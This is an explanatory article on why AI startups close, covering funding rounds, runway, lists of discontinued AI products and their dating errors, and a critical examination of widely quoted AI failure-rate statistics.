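# Why AI startups fail: the record of discontinued companies and products, and the causes given

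## What an AI startup is and how it can end

An AI startup is a young company, usually funded by venture capital, whose main product depends on machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) or another AI technique. Products include chatbots, writing assistants, wearable devices and tools that automate office work. Many of these companies have closed after attracting users, press coverage and investment. A small, recent example is Ollie, a privacy-focused assistant for families that people used through Apple's messaging app. It raised $7.5 million and later announced that it would shut down on November 6, 2026. Its chief executive said that competition from other assistants had kept Ollie from growing fast enough to raise more money (Chen, 2026, *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App*).

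Because of how venture funding works, Ollie could not stay the same size for thirty years the way a bakery with loyal customers can.

### From one funding round to the next

A venture capital fund buys shares in many young private companies. It expects most of them to return little and a few to return enough to make up for the rest. The companies deliberately spend more than they earn to grow before competitors do, and they cover the gap by selling new shares every year or two. Each sale is called a funding round. A seed round pays a small team to build a product and find its first customers. A Series A round normally follows once the product has some revenue, and pays for a proper sales effort. A Series B round pays for expanding a product that already sells.

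Carta, whose software keeps shareholder records for startups, publishes typical sizes for these rounds. The medians below come from Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*. They cover more than 1,000 rounds that software companies raised in the six months to July 2026. Walker guesses that at least half of the companies are AI businesses.

| Round | Money raised | Valuation of the company | Share of the company sold |
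|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $4.1 million | $24.3 million | 18% |
| Series A | $14.4 million | $80 million | 18% |
| Series B | $25 million | $191 million | 12% |

The valuation is the price that the round sets for the whole company. Investors who pay $14.4 million for 18% of a startup value it at $80 million, and they will want the next investors to value it higher.

Investors judge whether that is likely by looking first at annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of a company's current subscriptions. Roseanne Wincek, an investor at Renegade Partners, said that $1 million of recurring revenue used to be enough for a Series A, but that a startup now probably needs that much for "a decent seed" (Chittum, 2026, *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances*). She makes an exception for founders with famous résumés, some of whom raise very large rounds with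 a slide deck and no product.

A boom in funding helps the typical founder less than one might expect. US startups raised $42 billion in Series A rounds from January to October 2026, 60% more than a year earlier, but Chittum notes that the number of rounds stayed close to its recent average of 1,200 a year. The money went into bigger rounds. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports that AI companies received more than 60% of the venture capital Carta recorded in the first quarter. Among AI companies, a handful of model developers raise money at valuations that other startups do not reach.

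Most startups never reach the next round, or reach it late. Walker (2026), in *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows*, followed 12,249 seed rounds. Of the companies that raised seed money in the last quarter of 2019, 32.6% had a Series A within two years. No group since the third quarter of 2021 has reached 30%. The step from Series A to Series B also depends heavily on when a company raises money. In *Series A to Series B Is the Hardest Startup Leap*, which covers 10,562 companies, Walker (2026) found that about 40% of those that raised a Series A in 2020 had a Series B two years later, against 10 to 12% of those that raised in 2022. Interest rates rose and investors became cautious, which probably explains the drop better than a decline in founders' ability.

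### Runway, and why users do not guarantee survival

A startup between rounds has a limited time to reach the next one. Its runway is the number of months it can operate before its cash is gone:

runway = cash ÷ monthly net spending

Net spending means costs minus income. For example, a startup that has just raised the median seed round of $4.1 million might spend $230,000 a month, mostly on salaries, and receive $30,000 a month from customers. Its net spending would be $200,000 a month, so its runway would be 20.5 months.

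An AI product costs money every time someone uses it, because a model has to run on expensive computers to produce each answer. If the product becomes popular and new free users add $50,000 to the monthly computing bill, net spending rises to $250,000 a month and the runway falls to 16.4 months, which gives the startup four months less to find new money.

Neither figure leaves much time to raise a Series A. Among companies that raised one, the median time from seed to Series A was about 23 months in the second half of 2025, according to Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data*. The startup in the example would have to raise one faster than that, or keep going by dismissing staff, charging more, or asking its existing investors for a small extra sum, called a bridge round.

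Data from closures are consistent with this. SimpleClosure, a firm that winds up startups for a fee, reports in *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026) that its clients closed a median of 2.28 years after their last funding round, the same as a year before. The AI companies among them had a median of $30,000 left in the bank, and 91% still had some cash. SimpleClosure takes this as a sign that founders are stopping before the runway ends. But $30,000 would keep the startup in the example going for less than five days. Even if most of these companies had already let their staff go, the sum looks more like money for the final paperwork than a sign that founders stopped early.

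### Product-market fit, pilots and wrappers

Product-market fit would persuade an investor to extend the runway. A product has it when enough customers want the product and will keep using and paying for it. Sign-ups are weak evidence of this, since trying a free AI tool takes only a minute. An app with 100,000 registered users, of whom 2,000 pay $10 a month, has recurring revenue of $240,000 a year. It would need more than 8,300 subscribers at that price to reach the $1 million that Wincek mentions. Investors can therefore turn the company down for having too few paying customers, even if a newspaper has accurately reported that it has 100,000 users.

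Startups that sell to businesses face a similar gap between interest and purchase. Their customers often begin with a pilot, a limited trial within the organisation before a full purchase. A pilot may bring in a fee and a well-known customer to name on the startup's website, but the customer has no obligation to continue afterwards. A young company can lose nearly all its revenue if ten pilots end in the same quarter.

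Many recent AI startups have also sold wrappers, which are products built mainly on another company's AI model, with an interface and instructions added. For example, a tool for drafting legal letters might pass each request to a model from OpenAI or Google and tidy up the reply. A small team can make a wrapper in weeks, and so can its competitors. SimpleClosure's *State of Startup Shutdowns* (2025) describes wrappers among the firm's clients that found early usage but could not turn it into a lasting business. Changes in model makers' prices cut into their margins, their customers could switch easily, and the same abilities soon became available elsewhere. SimpleClosure sees only companies that closed, so its account cannot show how many wrappers did well.

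### The ways a startup can end

A startup that cannot raise its next round of funding has options besides closing. The people involved fare very differently under each, and the table shows what usually happens to them.

| Ending | Founders | Investors | Staff | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Own worthless shares, but can start again | Lose most or all of their money | Lose their jobs | Lose the product, usually with notice |
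| Silent closure | May face old tax and filing duties for years | Lose their money, and may learn of it late | Lose their jobs, sometimes with pay outstanding | Lose the product and perhaps their data without warning |
| Bankruptcy | Lose much of their control to a court process | Stand behind lenders and suppliers | Often lose their jobs | Keep the product only if it goes on operating |
| Sale | Gain a fortune or nothing, depending on the price | Get their money first | Keep their jobs if the buyer wants them | Depend on the buyer's plans |
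| Hire-and-license deal | Get senior jobs at a large company | May share in the licence fee | Split into those who move and those who stay | Keep a product that has lost its leaders |
| Pivot | Keep the company | Keep their shares in a different business | Keep their jobs if their skills still fit | Lose the old product |
| Survival without growth | Keep their salaries and control | Wait for a return that may never come | Keep their jobs, with shares they cannot sell | Keep the product |

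Closure is the end of a company's operations, with or without bankruptcy. An orderly closure takes some money and care. Ollie, for example, promised its subscribers refunds for unused months and instructions for exporting their data. In PYMNTS's *SimpleClosure CEO Says Automating Shutdowns Breaks the Taboo Around Startup Failures*, SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, says a closure also affects suppliers, banks, tax authorities and state regulators.

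Staff and users may also lose control of what they wrote. Companies that train AI models have begun to buy the code and internal messages of defunct startups. One founder got roughly $25,000 for a code base and expected perhaps $15,000 more for files and messages from services such as Slack and Google, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its chatbot Grok. Constantin adds that in Europe a defunct company cannot sell data it never had a right to.

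In a silent closure, nobody announces anything, and outsiders notice only when the website stops working. Such closures are hard to count. Carta's *Startup shutdowns continued to accelerate in Q1 2024* (2024) counted 254 closures in that quarter, all of them startups that told Carta they were leaving because they were going out of business. Many others left without giving a reason. Some of those had presumably closed too, and some may just have switched to another supplier.

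Bankruptcy is a legal procedure for a company that cannot pay its debts. A court supervises how creditors are paid, and the company may keep operating during the process, so a bankrupt startup can still have a working product and millions of users. A startup with few debts can close without going bankrupt.

Sales cause the most confusion, because "acquired" can describe either a success or a rescue. Investors in startups normally hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and staff receive anything. Suppose a startup has raised the median seed and Series A rounds, $18.5 million in total, and then sells for $15 million. The investors take the whole $15 million and still lose $3.5 million. The founders and employees get nothing for their shares, but the press reports an acquisition. In other cases the buyer takes only the company's assets. InternetUA's *Кладовище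 ШІ* (2026) ("The AI graveyard") reports that Humane, which made a wearable AI device and had raised $230 million, shut its business and its assets went to the computer maker HP.

In an acquihire, a company buys a startup mainly for its people. SimpleClosure cites figures from the data company PitchBook showing 181 such deals in AI and machine learning in 2024 and 322 in 2025. In a hire-and-license deal, a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the startup, which continues under the people who remain. Google made such a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, which has since filed for bankruptcy, according to *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026).

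A startup's shutdown can affect its users and its founder very differently. Paying customers of Relay, which sold a tool for automating office tasks, were due to lose access on September 14, 2026. The founder, Jacob Bank, returned to Google as a vice president of product for the Chrome browser, and some of the staff also joined Chrome, according to Ghanaian Times' *AI automation startup Relay shuts down, staff joins Google's Chrome team* (2026). Relay belongs on any list of discontinued products, though someone tracking what became of founders would probably count Bank as a success.

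A startup can also survive, either by pivoting, which means changing its product or market, or by keeping a modest business going without the growth its investors paid for. In *Orphaned startups*, Walker expects that among companies that raised a Series A in 2021 and then stalled, a few will find new growth through a pivot and the vast majority will not. New investors seldom fund these companies. Walker (2026), in *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down*, observes that investors seem to prefer new AI companies to a business that raised its seed round four years ago. For a fund that needs a few enormous winners, a company that only covers its costs is close to a loss, even if its customers would not call it a failure.

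### Companies, products and internal projects

All of these endings concern companies. Much of what the press calls AI failure concerns something smaller.

Large companies often withdraw products and survive. In July 2026 OpenAI said it would end its Atlas browser on August 9, less than a year after launch, and move the browser's features into the ChatGPT desktop app (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). On the same day Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, argued that OpenAI had only changed its strategy. Both descriptions are fair, and neither involves a failed company. OpenAI's video service Sora and Notion Mail, an email program whose maker still sells its other software, are also discontinued products of surviving companies.

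An AI project that an ordinary firm abandons is even further removed from a startup's closure. An insurer might test a system for sorting claims, find that it saves no time and drop it. A startup loses a possible customer if it was piloting the system with the insurer, but the insurer's own engineers may have built it without any startup involved.

Popular accounts do not separate these events. *Кладовище штучного інтелекту* ("The graveyard of artificial intelligence"; Сизов, 2026) is a Ukrainian version of a list from the news site TechCrunch. It presents the ends of Relay and Character.AI alongside a figure from the research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence showing that companies eventually abandon about 42% of their AI initiatives. Six days later, InternetUA published another article, which cited S&P as saying that almost half of AI projects eventually fail, then turned directly to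 bankrupt startups. The S&P figure cannot be used as a failure rate for startups, because an insurer that drops two of its five AI projects has abandoned 40% of them and is still in business.

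## Lists of discontinued AI products and how they are made

Several websites keep lists of AI products that have disappeared. Most call themselves graveyards, after an older list of products that Google has withdrawn. The lists range from 7 entries to around 2,000, largely because their keepers disagree about what to include.

### Who keeps the lists

Dang.ai, a directory of AI tools that has operated since 2022 according to RankmyAI, keeps one of the longest lists of discontinued AI products. The list had 1,895 entries on November 20, 2026, as 象先志 (2026) reported in *AI这一年，倒下的APP们* ("The apps that fell in this year of AI"). 象先志 cautions that this is not a count of failed companies, because some of the tools merged into other products or changed their names.

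The company RightAIChoice re-checks more than 8,000 AI tools and publishes the date of each check. Its *AI Tool Mortality & Identity Drift* consists of two datasets. One has about 2,290 rows on products from Product Hunt, a website where makers present new products. The other covers 191 tools whose web addresses now lead somewhere else. These changes are hard to detect automatically because a page still loads at the address.

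Startups.RIP covers more than 1,738 companies, many unrelated to AI, that closed or were bought after going through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains startups. Its maker, Oscar Hong, uses an AI agent to write a post-mortem of each company and a plan for rebuilding its product. Readers asked how the agent could know why a company had failed, when even insiders often have to guess. Another reader pointed out that Optimizely, which is on the list, is still in business. Hong gives the voice-cloning company Lyrebird as an example of a startup that "folded", but the audio-editing company Descript bought it in 2019 and kept its team working on synthetic voices.

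The people who run other lists choose their cases by hand. *Killed by AI* had 74 entries in April 2026, including AI models and renamed products such as Google's chatbot Bard, which became Gemini. The Failed-ML list on GitHub, a code-sharing site, collects failed machine-learning projects, many of them inside large organisations. One is Amazon's abandoned system for rating job applicants. Failory's *7 Failed AI Startups & Analyses on Why they Failed* is closer to a set of short case studies.

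TechCrunch's list has the loosest entry rule. In Сизов's Ukrainian version, it includes products and startups that closed, changed their plans or fell well short of expectations. Only three of the first ten cases in the November version are startups: Character.AI, Relay and Ollie. The others include Apple's new Siri, which arrived late, and a redesign of ChatGPT that OpenAI reversed. The list also changes as news comes in. InternetUA's September summary includes neither Character.AI nor Ollie.

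| List | What qualifies | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| ToolDirectory.AI's AI Graveyard | Tools from its directory that closed or found a buyer | 170 in June 2026 |
| Dang.ai's AI Graveyard | Tools that stopped, merged or changed name | 1,895 in November 2026 |
| RightAIChoice, Product Hunt data | AI tools that launched on Product Hunt | About 2,290 rows |
| RightAIChoice, redirect data | Tools whose address leads elsewhere | 191 |
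| Startups.RIP | Y Combinator startups that closed or found a buyer | More than 1,738 |
| Killed by AI | Models, apps and startups, including renamed ones | 74 in April 2026 |
| TechCrunch's list | Closures, changes of plan and disappointments | At least 10 in November 2026 |

Publishing a list of discontinued AI products can be good for business. ToolDirectory.AI and Dang.ai run directories of tools that people can still use, and their lists of discontinued ones bring them visitors and press coverage. Startups.RIP charges $20 a month for full access. RightAIChoice gives its data away, which advertises its checking service. The entries may still be accurate, but publishers may have a reason to keep doubtful ones, because longer lists attract more attention and checking takes time.

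### ToolDirectory.AI's count

ToolDirectory.AI has published the most detail about its own list. Its staff mark every tool in the directory as active, closed or acquired. They learn of announced closures and sales from news and company statements, and find the rest by checking for websites that no longer work. *The AI graveyard report* (Weiss, 2026) analysed the 170 entries that the list had in June. Of these tools, 105 (62%) had closed, and other companies had bought the remaining 65 (38%).

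| Year of closure or acquisition | Tools |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 |
| 2023 | 22 |
| 2024 | 44 |
| 2025 | 73 |
| 2026, to mid-June | 23 |

The years add up to 166, so four entries apparently have no date. Weiss also gives the eight largest categories.

| Category | Tools closed or acquired |
|---|---|
| Developer tools | 24 |
| AI art and image creation | 18 |
| AI infrastructure | 17 |
| Marketing and search optimisation | 12 |
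| AI and machine-learning models | 11 |
| Customer support | 11 |
| Workflow automation | 11 |
| AI content writing | 10 |

Weiss acknowledges several limits to these figures. The list covers only tools that the directory had chosen to follow, which favours better-known ones. A lapsed web address shows that a tool has gone, but not why. The category figures are raw counts. The 2026 figure will rise because staff often confirm closures months after they happen. An acquired tool may still be running under its new owner.

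### Working products among the dead

Readers had already run into the last of those problems in early May 2026, when StriverGuy posted the list as *AI Product Graveyard* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They quickly found products on it that they were using. One had just used Reclaim, a calendar app, to book a meeting. Others named Langfuse, which helps developers monitor AI applications; Streamlit, which turns data into simple web apps; and Weights & Biases, which tracks the training of AI models.

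*AI tools that died (or got acquired) in 2025–2026* (Weiss, 2026) lists four products as acquired by Dropbox, ClickHouse, Snowflake and CoreWeave. It counts a sale as an ending, but its introduction refers to products "acquired and folded into other products", a description that does not fit these four. Another entry wrongly lists Bing AI as acquired by Microsoft, which built it. The list also omits Sora, which OpenAI had closed in March, and Phind, a search engine for programmers that had closed in January.

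The total then rose and fell within six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | Acquired | Closed or offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | 100 | 38 | 62 |
| May 7 | 142 | 62 | 80 |
| May 17 | 196 | 101 | 95 |
| June 18 | 170 | 65 | 105 |

The early May figures combine PulseAugur's *Hundreds of AI tools have shut down or been acquired* with a Hacker News reader's count of the acquisitions. The May 7 figures come from Boing Boing's *AI Graveyard*, and the last two rows come from Weiss. Between mid-May and mid-June, the number of acquisitions fell by 36 and closures rose by 10. Weiss's June report does not explain the drop. The list's keepers may have removed products that were still running, since Reclaim, which Dropbox bought in 2024, no longer appears on the list's page for that year, *AI tools that died in 2024*. Sora and Phind are now on the list.

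Some errors remained after the clean-up. The 2024 page has separate entries for OctoML and OctoAI, which are two names for one company that the chipmaker NVIDIA bought. Weiss names NVIDIA as the most active buyer, with six acquisitions, one of which may be this duplicate. The page also includes Magnific, an image tool, and Bench, a bookkeeping service, although it states that both still operate. Weiss's May article and the 2024 page give different buyers for two of the companies. Mokker's buyer is Photoroom in the article and soona on the page, and EigenTech's is Cohere in the article and Sirion on the page.

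The page *AI tools that shut down* has a larger mistake. It lists ROCM, an "open software platform for GPU compute", as having shut down in November 2023. That description fits ROCm, AMD's software for running AI and other heavy computing on its chips, and AMD has released several new versions since then. The site check probably failed on an old address.

### When a tool died and when someone noticed

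*The AI Product Graveyard* (2026), a blog post of May 5, reported 88 closures and acquisitions on the list "in 2026 alone" and took them as a sign of a high and accelerating rate of failure. PulseAugur's machine-written summary repeated the number. Six weeks after the post, Weiss counted 23 for the same year.

According to a Hacker News reader, the other 12 of the 100 entries in early May were listed under "Year unknown". Every dated entry was therefore dated 2026, although the list included acquisitions from several years earlier. This would happen if the keepers had entered the date when they noticed each ending or added it to the list.

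The dates of individual entries also changed. The blog post's examples from the 2026 group include Acobot, a sales chatbot; Airfront, an email tool; and AiBud WP, a writing plug-in for websites. The later version says all three ended in 2024. Boing Boing saw the meeting platform Sessions and the data-analysis tool Avanzai listed under April 2026, but Sessions has since moved to December 2024 and Avanzai to October 2025. The list's keepers had almost certainly mistaken the date they detected a shutdown for the date it happened, and by June they had corrected at least part of the list.

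The new dates are also estimates. For Stellaris AI, a University of Hong Kong spin-off, the list gives October 2025, when a web archive last saved a working copy of its site. The site could have gone down at any time between then and the check that found it offline. The business may have closed before October, because companies usually pay for a web address a year at a time and a site can stay up after the company stops operating.

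*AI Resources Archive*, a list of AI projects that have stopped or gone a long time without an update, uses the more careful label "Archived Date" for its date column. Many of its entries share a date in December 2025, but with this label readers are unlikely to think that the projects all ended then.

Correcting the dates removes the apparent surge in 2026. Twenty-three endings in five and a half months is a rate of about 50 a year, fewer than the 73 in 2025. Endings discovered late will probably narrow or close the gap.

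### Most closures are silent

Weiss did not expect so few of the closures to be announced. Of the 105 closures, 34 were announced, while in 68 the tool's web address lapsed without notice. Weiss gives the unannounced share as 64%, though 68 out of 105 is closer to 65%.

The true share of silent closures could be higher. The page of tools that shut down, which leaves out the lapsed addresses, has 38 entries. For 15 of them, the only evidence of a shutdown is an unreachable site. If those 15 were also silent closures, the share would be about 79%. Boing Boing's figures from early May give a share in between, 76%, based on 61 tools that had gone offline and 19 that had announced a closure.

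It could also be lower. Weiss writes that these companies sent no farewell email, but checking a website cannot establish that. A small company may have written to its customers and then taken down the site along with any notice on it. Some dead addresses also belong to products that moved. In the May article, Weiss lists several products that changed their names, such as the coding tool Codeium, which became Windsurf, and advises readers to check those entries if a search for the old name fails. The list marks camelQA as closed because its address leads to camelAI, which the list describes as an unrelated product. The similar names suggest that the company may have pivoted.

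A check for dead websites also misses startups that have effectively stopped operating but still have a working site. Griffith (2016), a journalist at *Fortune*, profiled 488 startups between 2012 and 2014 and later tried to find out how many had failed. This was difficult because few had collapsed in public and most were in limbo, with websites and apps that still worked. These startups predated the AI boom and were not mainly AI companies, but an AI tool can stay online in the same way.

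Most closures of small AI tools therefore seem to be silent. The 64% figure reflects what one directory's staff could find, and I would not rely much on its second digit.

### Counts and rates

Developer tools head Weiss's table with 24 endings, and the report calls the leading categories the "deadliest". A reader could easily conclude that a new developer tool is more likely to fail than a new writing assistant. That would require a rate:

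closure rate = tools that closed during a year ÷ tools operating at the start of that year

If the directory had 1,200 developer tools and 100 writing tools, and all the endings in the table were closures in a single year, the 24 developer tools would be 2% of their category and the 10 writing tools would be 10% of theirs. Writing tools would have fewer closures but five times the closure rate. The real table does not show which category has the higher rate, because it has no category totals, covers several years and includes acquisitions. Weiss notes that acquisitions are concentrated in AI infrastructure, so many of the 17 tools in that row may have ended well for their founders.

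A tool on ToolDirectory.AI's list can also belong to more than one category, so it may appear in the table twice. SimpleClosure, the firm that winds up startups, assigns each company to a single category. AI companies made up 14.4% of its closures in the first half of 2026, and companies selling other software to businesses by subscription made up 27.3%. These are shares of the firm's clients, so they do not show that AI companies are less likely to close.

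The yearly figures have the same weakness. The number of endings on the list roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, which Weiss describes as a tripling of the "death rate". But the number of AI tools also grew quickly after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so more would have closed even if each one's chance of closing had stayed the same.

Weiss makes a stronger claim in the May article, writing that half the tools in the directory a year earlier are now in the graveyard. The graveyard had 196 entries at the time, many of them from before 2025, so the claim could be true only if the directory had held fewer than 400 tools. Weiss does not give the total. A similar calculation for Dang.ai would also be unreliable. The description on AlternativeTo's *Dang AI* mentions more than 5,000 tools, and 1,895 is 38% of 5,000, but the description is undated and may or may not count the discontinued tools.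 The 38% would also reflect several years of discontinued tools, not one.

### Chinese products

The closed products listed by ToolDirectory.AI are mostly Western, with occasional exceptions such as Stellaris AI. Chinese-language sources have fuller records of Chinese products. According to 象先志, the technology site Zhidongxi counted at least 25 Chinese AI apps in 2025 that had closed, left the app stores or gone without updates for a long time. Two sizeable apps among them closed in November 2025. Maopaoya, from the model developer StepFun, had more than 6 million downloads when it closed on November 5, and XEVA, from the chatbot company Xiaoice, had more than 3 million.

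Large companies account for many of the later cases. 钛媒体's *188天就退场，大厂AI 产品正在加速洗牌* ("Gone in 188 days") surveys launches and withdrawals by eight Chinese companies in ten kinds of AI product. The title refers to QClaw, a Tencent assistant that began public testing on March 20, 2026. After 188 days, Tencent announced that it would close QClaw in December and help users move their data to WorkBuddy, another of its products. 象先志 objects to grouping such decisions with the closures of startups that ran out of money, arguing that the parent company is only rearranging its products.

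Worldwide totals vary even more than the lists do. *Personal Agent，为什么都停在付款之前？* ("Why do personal agents all stop short of payment?") (智械岛, 2026) reports that at least 392 AI tools closed in 2025, citing only "incomplete statistics". ToolDirectory.AI lists 73 endings for that year, including acquisitions.

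## Do AI startups fail more often than other startups?

Records of actual closures do not yet show whether AI startups close more or less often than other startups of the same age, but they are more useful than the alarming figures often quoted. Many websites say that 90% of AI startups fail, against about 70% of other technology companies, without citing a study that compared the two. Other figures, such as a 95% failure rate for AI pilots, describe projects inside ordinary organisations.

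### "90% of AI startups fail"

*Top 35 Startup Failure Rate Statistics Worth Knowing In 2026*, a page by the marketing agency Digital Silk, gives the rates of 90% and 70% without naming a study. It also puts the failure rate of all startups at 90%, which would mean that AI startups fail as often as others. *Why AI-Native Startups Fail* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Clarifai, says that roughly 90% of AI-native startups fold within their first year, citing unnamed "studies".

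The fact-checking site Lenz (2026) collected several versions of the claim. The earliest dated version is from September 2024, when the organisation AI4SP put the failure rate of "AI and tech startups" at 92%. Lenz found no transparent method behind it. The figure also combines AI startups with other technology startups, so even if it were sound, it could not show that AI startups do worse. Trixly AI, another company on Lenz's list, credits MIT with finding that 95% of startups fail within a few years. This is probably a garbled version of the MIT figure on pilots, which was not about startups.

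The claim that 90% of AI startups fail in their first year also fits badly with SimpleClosure's data. If it were true, the median age at closure would be under one year, but it was 2.30 years among the AI companies that SimpleClosure closed in the first half of 2026. The true median could be lower, because startups that collapse within months may be less likely to pay for a formal closure. But a 90% rate would be more than four times the first-year failure rate of roughly 20% that Digital Silk gives for private-sector businesses in general.

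Long before the AI boom, people were saying that nine out of ten startups fail. Griffith (2017), in *Conventional Wisdom Says 90% of Startups Fail. Data Says Otherwise*, checked this against data from the investment firm Cambridge Associates, which had tracked venture investments in 27,259 startups between 1990 and 2010. The firm counted a startup as a failure if it returned no more to investors than they had put in. This broad measure includes companies that found a buyer but made their investors no profit. By this measure, the failure rate reached 79% in the dotcom bust of 2000 and had not risen above 60% since 2001. These data are too old to cover today's AI startups, but a 90% failure rate would be higher than the rate in the dotcom bust.

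A failure rate must also cover a specific period of time. SimpleClosure's 2025 report says that 93% of startups ultimately shut down, but most businesses of any kind close eventually.

One figure in Lenz's collection does have a period and a comparison group. The website IdeaProof gives a five-year failure rate of 72% for AI and machine-learning companies and 63% for software companies. But the figure appears in a database of failed startups, and calculating a failure rate also requires a count of survivors. The figure also can't describe startups founded after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, because none of them was four years old when IdeaProof published it in March 2026.

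### "More than 80% of AI projects fail"

*The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in August 2024 by the American policy research institute RAND, repeats outside estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other information-technology projects. People usually credit the figure to RAND, but RAND studied why AI projects fail and did not measure how many do. It interviewed 50 people from industry and 15 academics between August and December 2023, according to IntuitionLabs' comparison of failure studies, *Enterprise AI Deployment Failures and Outcomes in 2026* (2026).

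Similar estimates had been circulating for years. *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (Kahn, 2022) cites then-recent surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate of A.I. projects between 83% and 92%. These figures were executives' opinions, and the article profiles a man who sells software meant to solve the problem.

Another popular figure, 85%, began as a forecast. In 2018 the research firm Gartner predicted that 85% of AI projects through 2022 would deliver "erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. *Why do AI Projects Fail?* (Boudreau, 2025) explains that writers turned this into a finding that 85% of projects fail. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests the same origin, with less certainty. The two claims are very different, because a system can make some biased or mistaken predictions and still be worth keeping.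 Gartner has since predicted that companies will cancel more than 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027, and Boudreau hopes that people won't mistake this forecast for a fact too.

RAND's figure changed as others repeated it. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* credits the number to RAND's own research and compares it with the failure rate of "non-AI technology-related startups". RAND's comparison was with IT projects, and the change could easily lead readers to take the 80% as a figure about companies. The business site MyBusinessFuture gives 80.3%, citing a 2025 RAND study called "Why AI Projects Fail" and referring to 65 "case files". RAND interviewed 65 people about the causes of failure, and such interviews cannot yield a failure rate to one decimal place.

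A false claim that RAND studied 2,400 AI projects also circulated in 2026. *The AI Failure Pattern Library* (Sneider, 2026) credits a set of more than 2,400 initiatives to a different organisation, Pertama Partners. Someone may have combined Pertama Partners' figure with RAND's better-known name.

### "95% of generative AI pilots fail"

This figure comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from NANDA, an MIT project on systems that let AI agents work together. Between January and June 2025, they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They estimated how many organisations had reached each stage of adopting two kinds of AI tool.

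| Stage | General tools such as ChatGPT | Tools built for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives said that it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.

The 95% includes every organisation except the 5% that succeeded with a task-specific tool. It therefore counts the 40% that never investigated such a tool and another 40% that investigated one but did not run a pilot. Only 20% ran a pilot, and a quarter of those succeeded, so the failure rate among organisations that ran pilots was 75%. For general tools, the same calculation gives a failure rate of 20%.

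The report's wording makes the misreading easy. Its summary describes the 5% in one place as pilots that earn millions and in another as organisations that reached production, and it describes the 95% as organisations with no return. The figures most relevant to startups are also inconsistent. In one place, tools from outside partners reach deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for tools that organisations build themselves. A later table gives almost the same numbers as shares of all deployments. A startup could use only the first measure to estimate how often its pilots might lead to a sale. Rates of 67% and 33% also cannot average out to a success rate of a quarter unless "deployment" was an easier standard than success.

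Fortune (2025) brought the report to a wide audience that August. Its article described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but the report lists 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. The article also said the successful 5% achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", which the report's definition of success does not require.

In a detailed criticism published in February 2026, the podcast host Robert Wiblin points out that a quarter of the organisations that ran pilots succeeded, and that the 5% probably represents two or three of the 52 organisations interviewed (Wiblin, 2026). If it was three, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 16% even if the sample had been random, which it was not. Wiblin's own figure of a quarter is just as uncertain, because it would rest on about ten organisations. He also overstates the result when he writes that a quarter of custom tools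 "rapidly turn a profit", because a user's remark about productivity could count as success under the definition used.

Wiblin's other main objection is that all four authors were developing or selling the kind of agent technology that the report recommends, and did not disclose this as a conflict of interest. This gave them a reason to see existing tools as failing, though it does not make their numbers wrong. In the report, Challapally and colleagues call the figures "directionally accurate", note that they come from interviews and not company records, and warn that organisations may have defined success differently.

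Larger surveys give mixed results. IntuitionLabs cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 people, published in November 2025, in which 39% reported that AI had some effect on their organisation's operating profit. It also cites a survey of 900 organisations in Asia and the Pacific, which the computer maker Lenovo commissioned, in which fewer than 10% of trial projects met their business goals. Both results can be true, because a company that runs ten trials and profits from one would count as a success in the first survey and have a 90% failure rate in the second.

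### S&P Global's 42%

In October and November 2024, S&P Global surveyed 1,006 midlevel and senior professionals in North America and Europe (S&P Global, 2025). It asked what percentage of AI proofs of concept (small tests of whether an idea works) their organisation abandoned before production.

S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% in the previous year's survey. This figure is easy to confuse with the share of proofs of concept that the average organisation abandoned, which was 46%.

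Early press reports by Lazzaro (2025, *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail*) and CIO Dive (2025) correctly described the 42% as a share of companies but wrongly dated it to 2025. Later accounts, including the Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's list, misreported it as a share of projects.

S&P's 42% is the share of companies that abandoned most of their trials, which can differ greatly from the share of all trials abandoned. Suppose 100 companies run ten trials each, and 42 of them abandon most of theirs. If those 42 abandon six trials each and the others abandon none, the share of all trials abandoned is 25%. If the 42 abandon all ten and the others abandon five each, it is 71%.

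A company can also abandon most of its trials and still get what it wanted. If it tests tools from three startups and buys one, it has abandoned two-thirds of its trials. The other two startups have lost a possible customer, but all three might survive on sales to others. A startup's chance of closing depends on how many pilots it can win, what they cost to run and how much the customers who stay will pay, and none of these surveys measured that.

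### Shares of closures and shares of money

SimpleClosure's records are more direct evidence because they cover companies. In the first half of 2026, AI companies received $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion that investors put into US startups, or 86%. They made up only 14.4% of the companies that SimpleClosure closed. The firm concludes that its data do not yet show an "AI reckoning".

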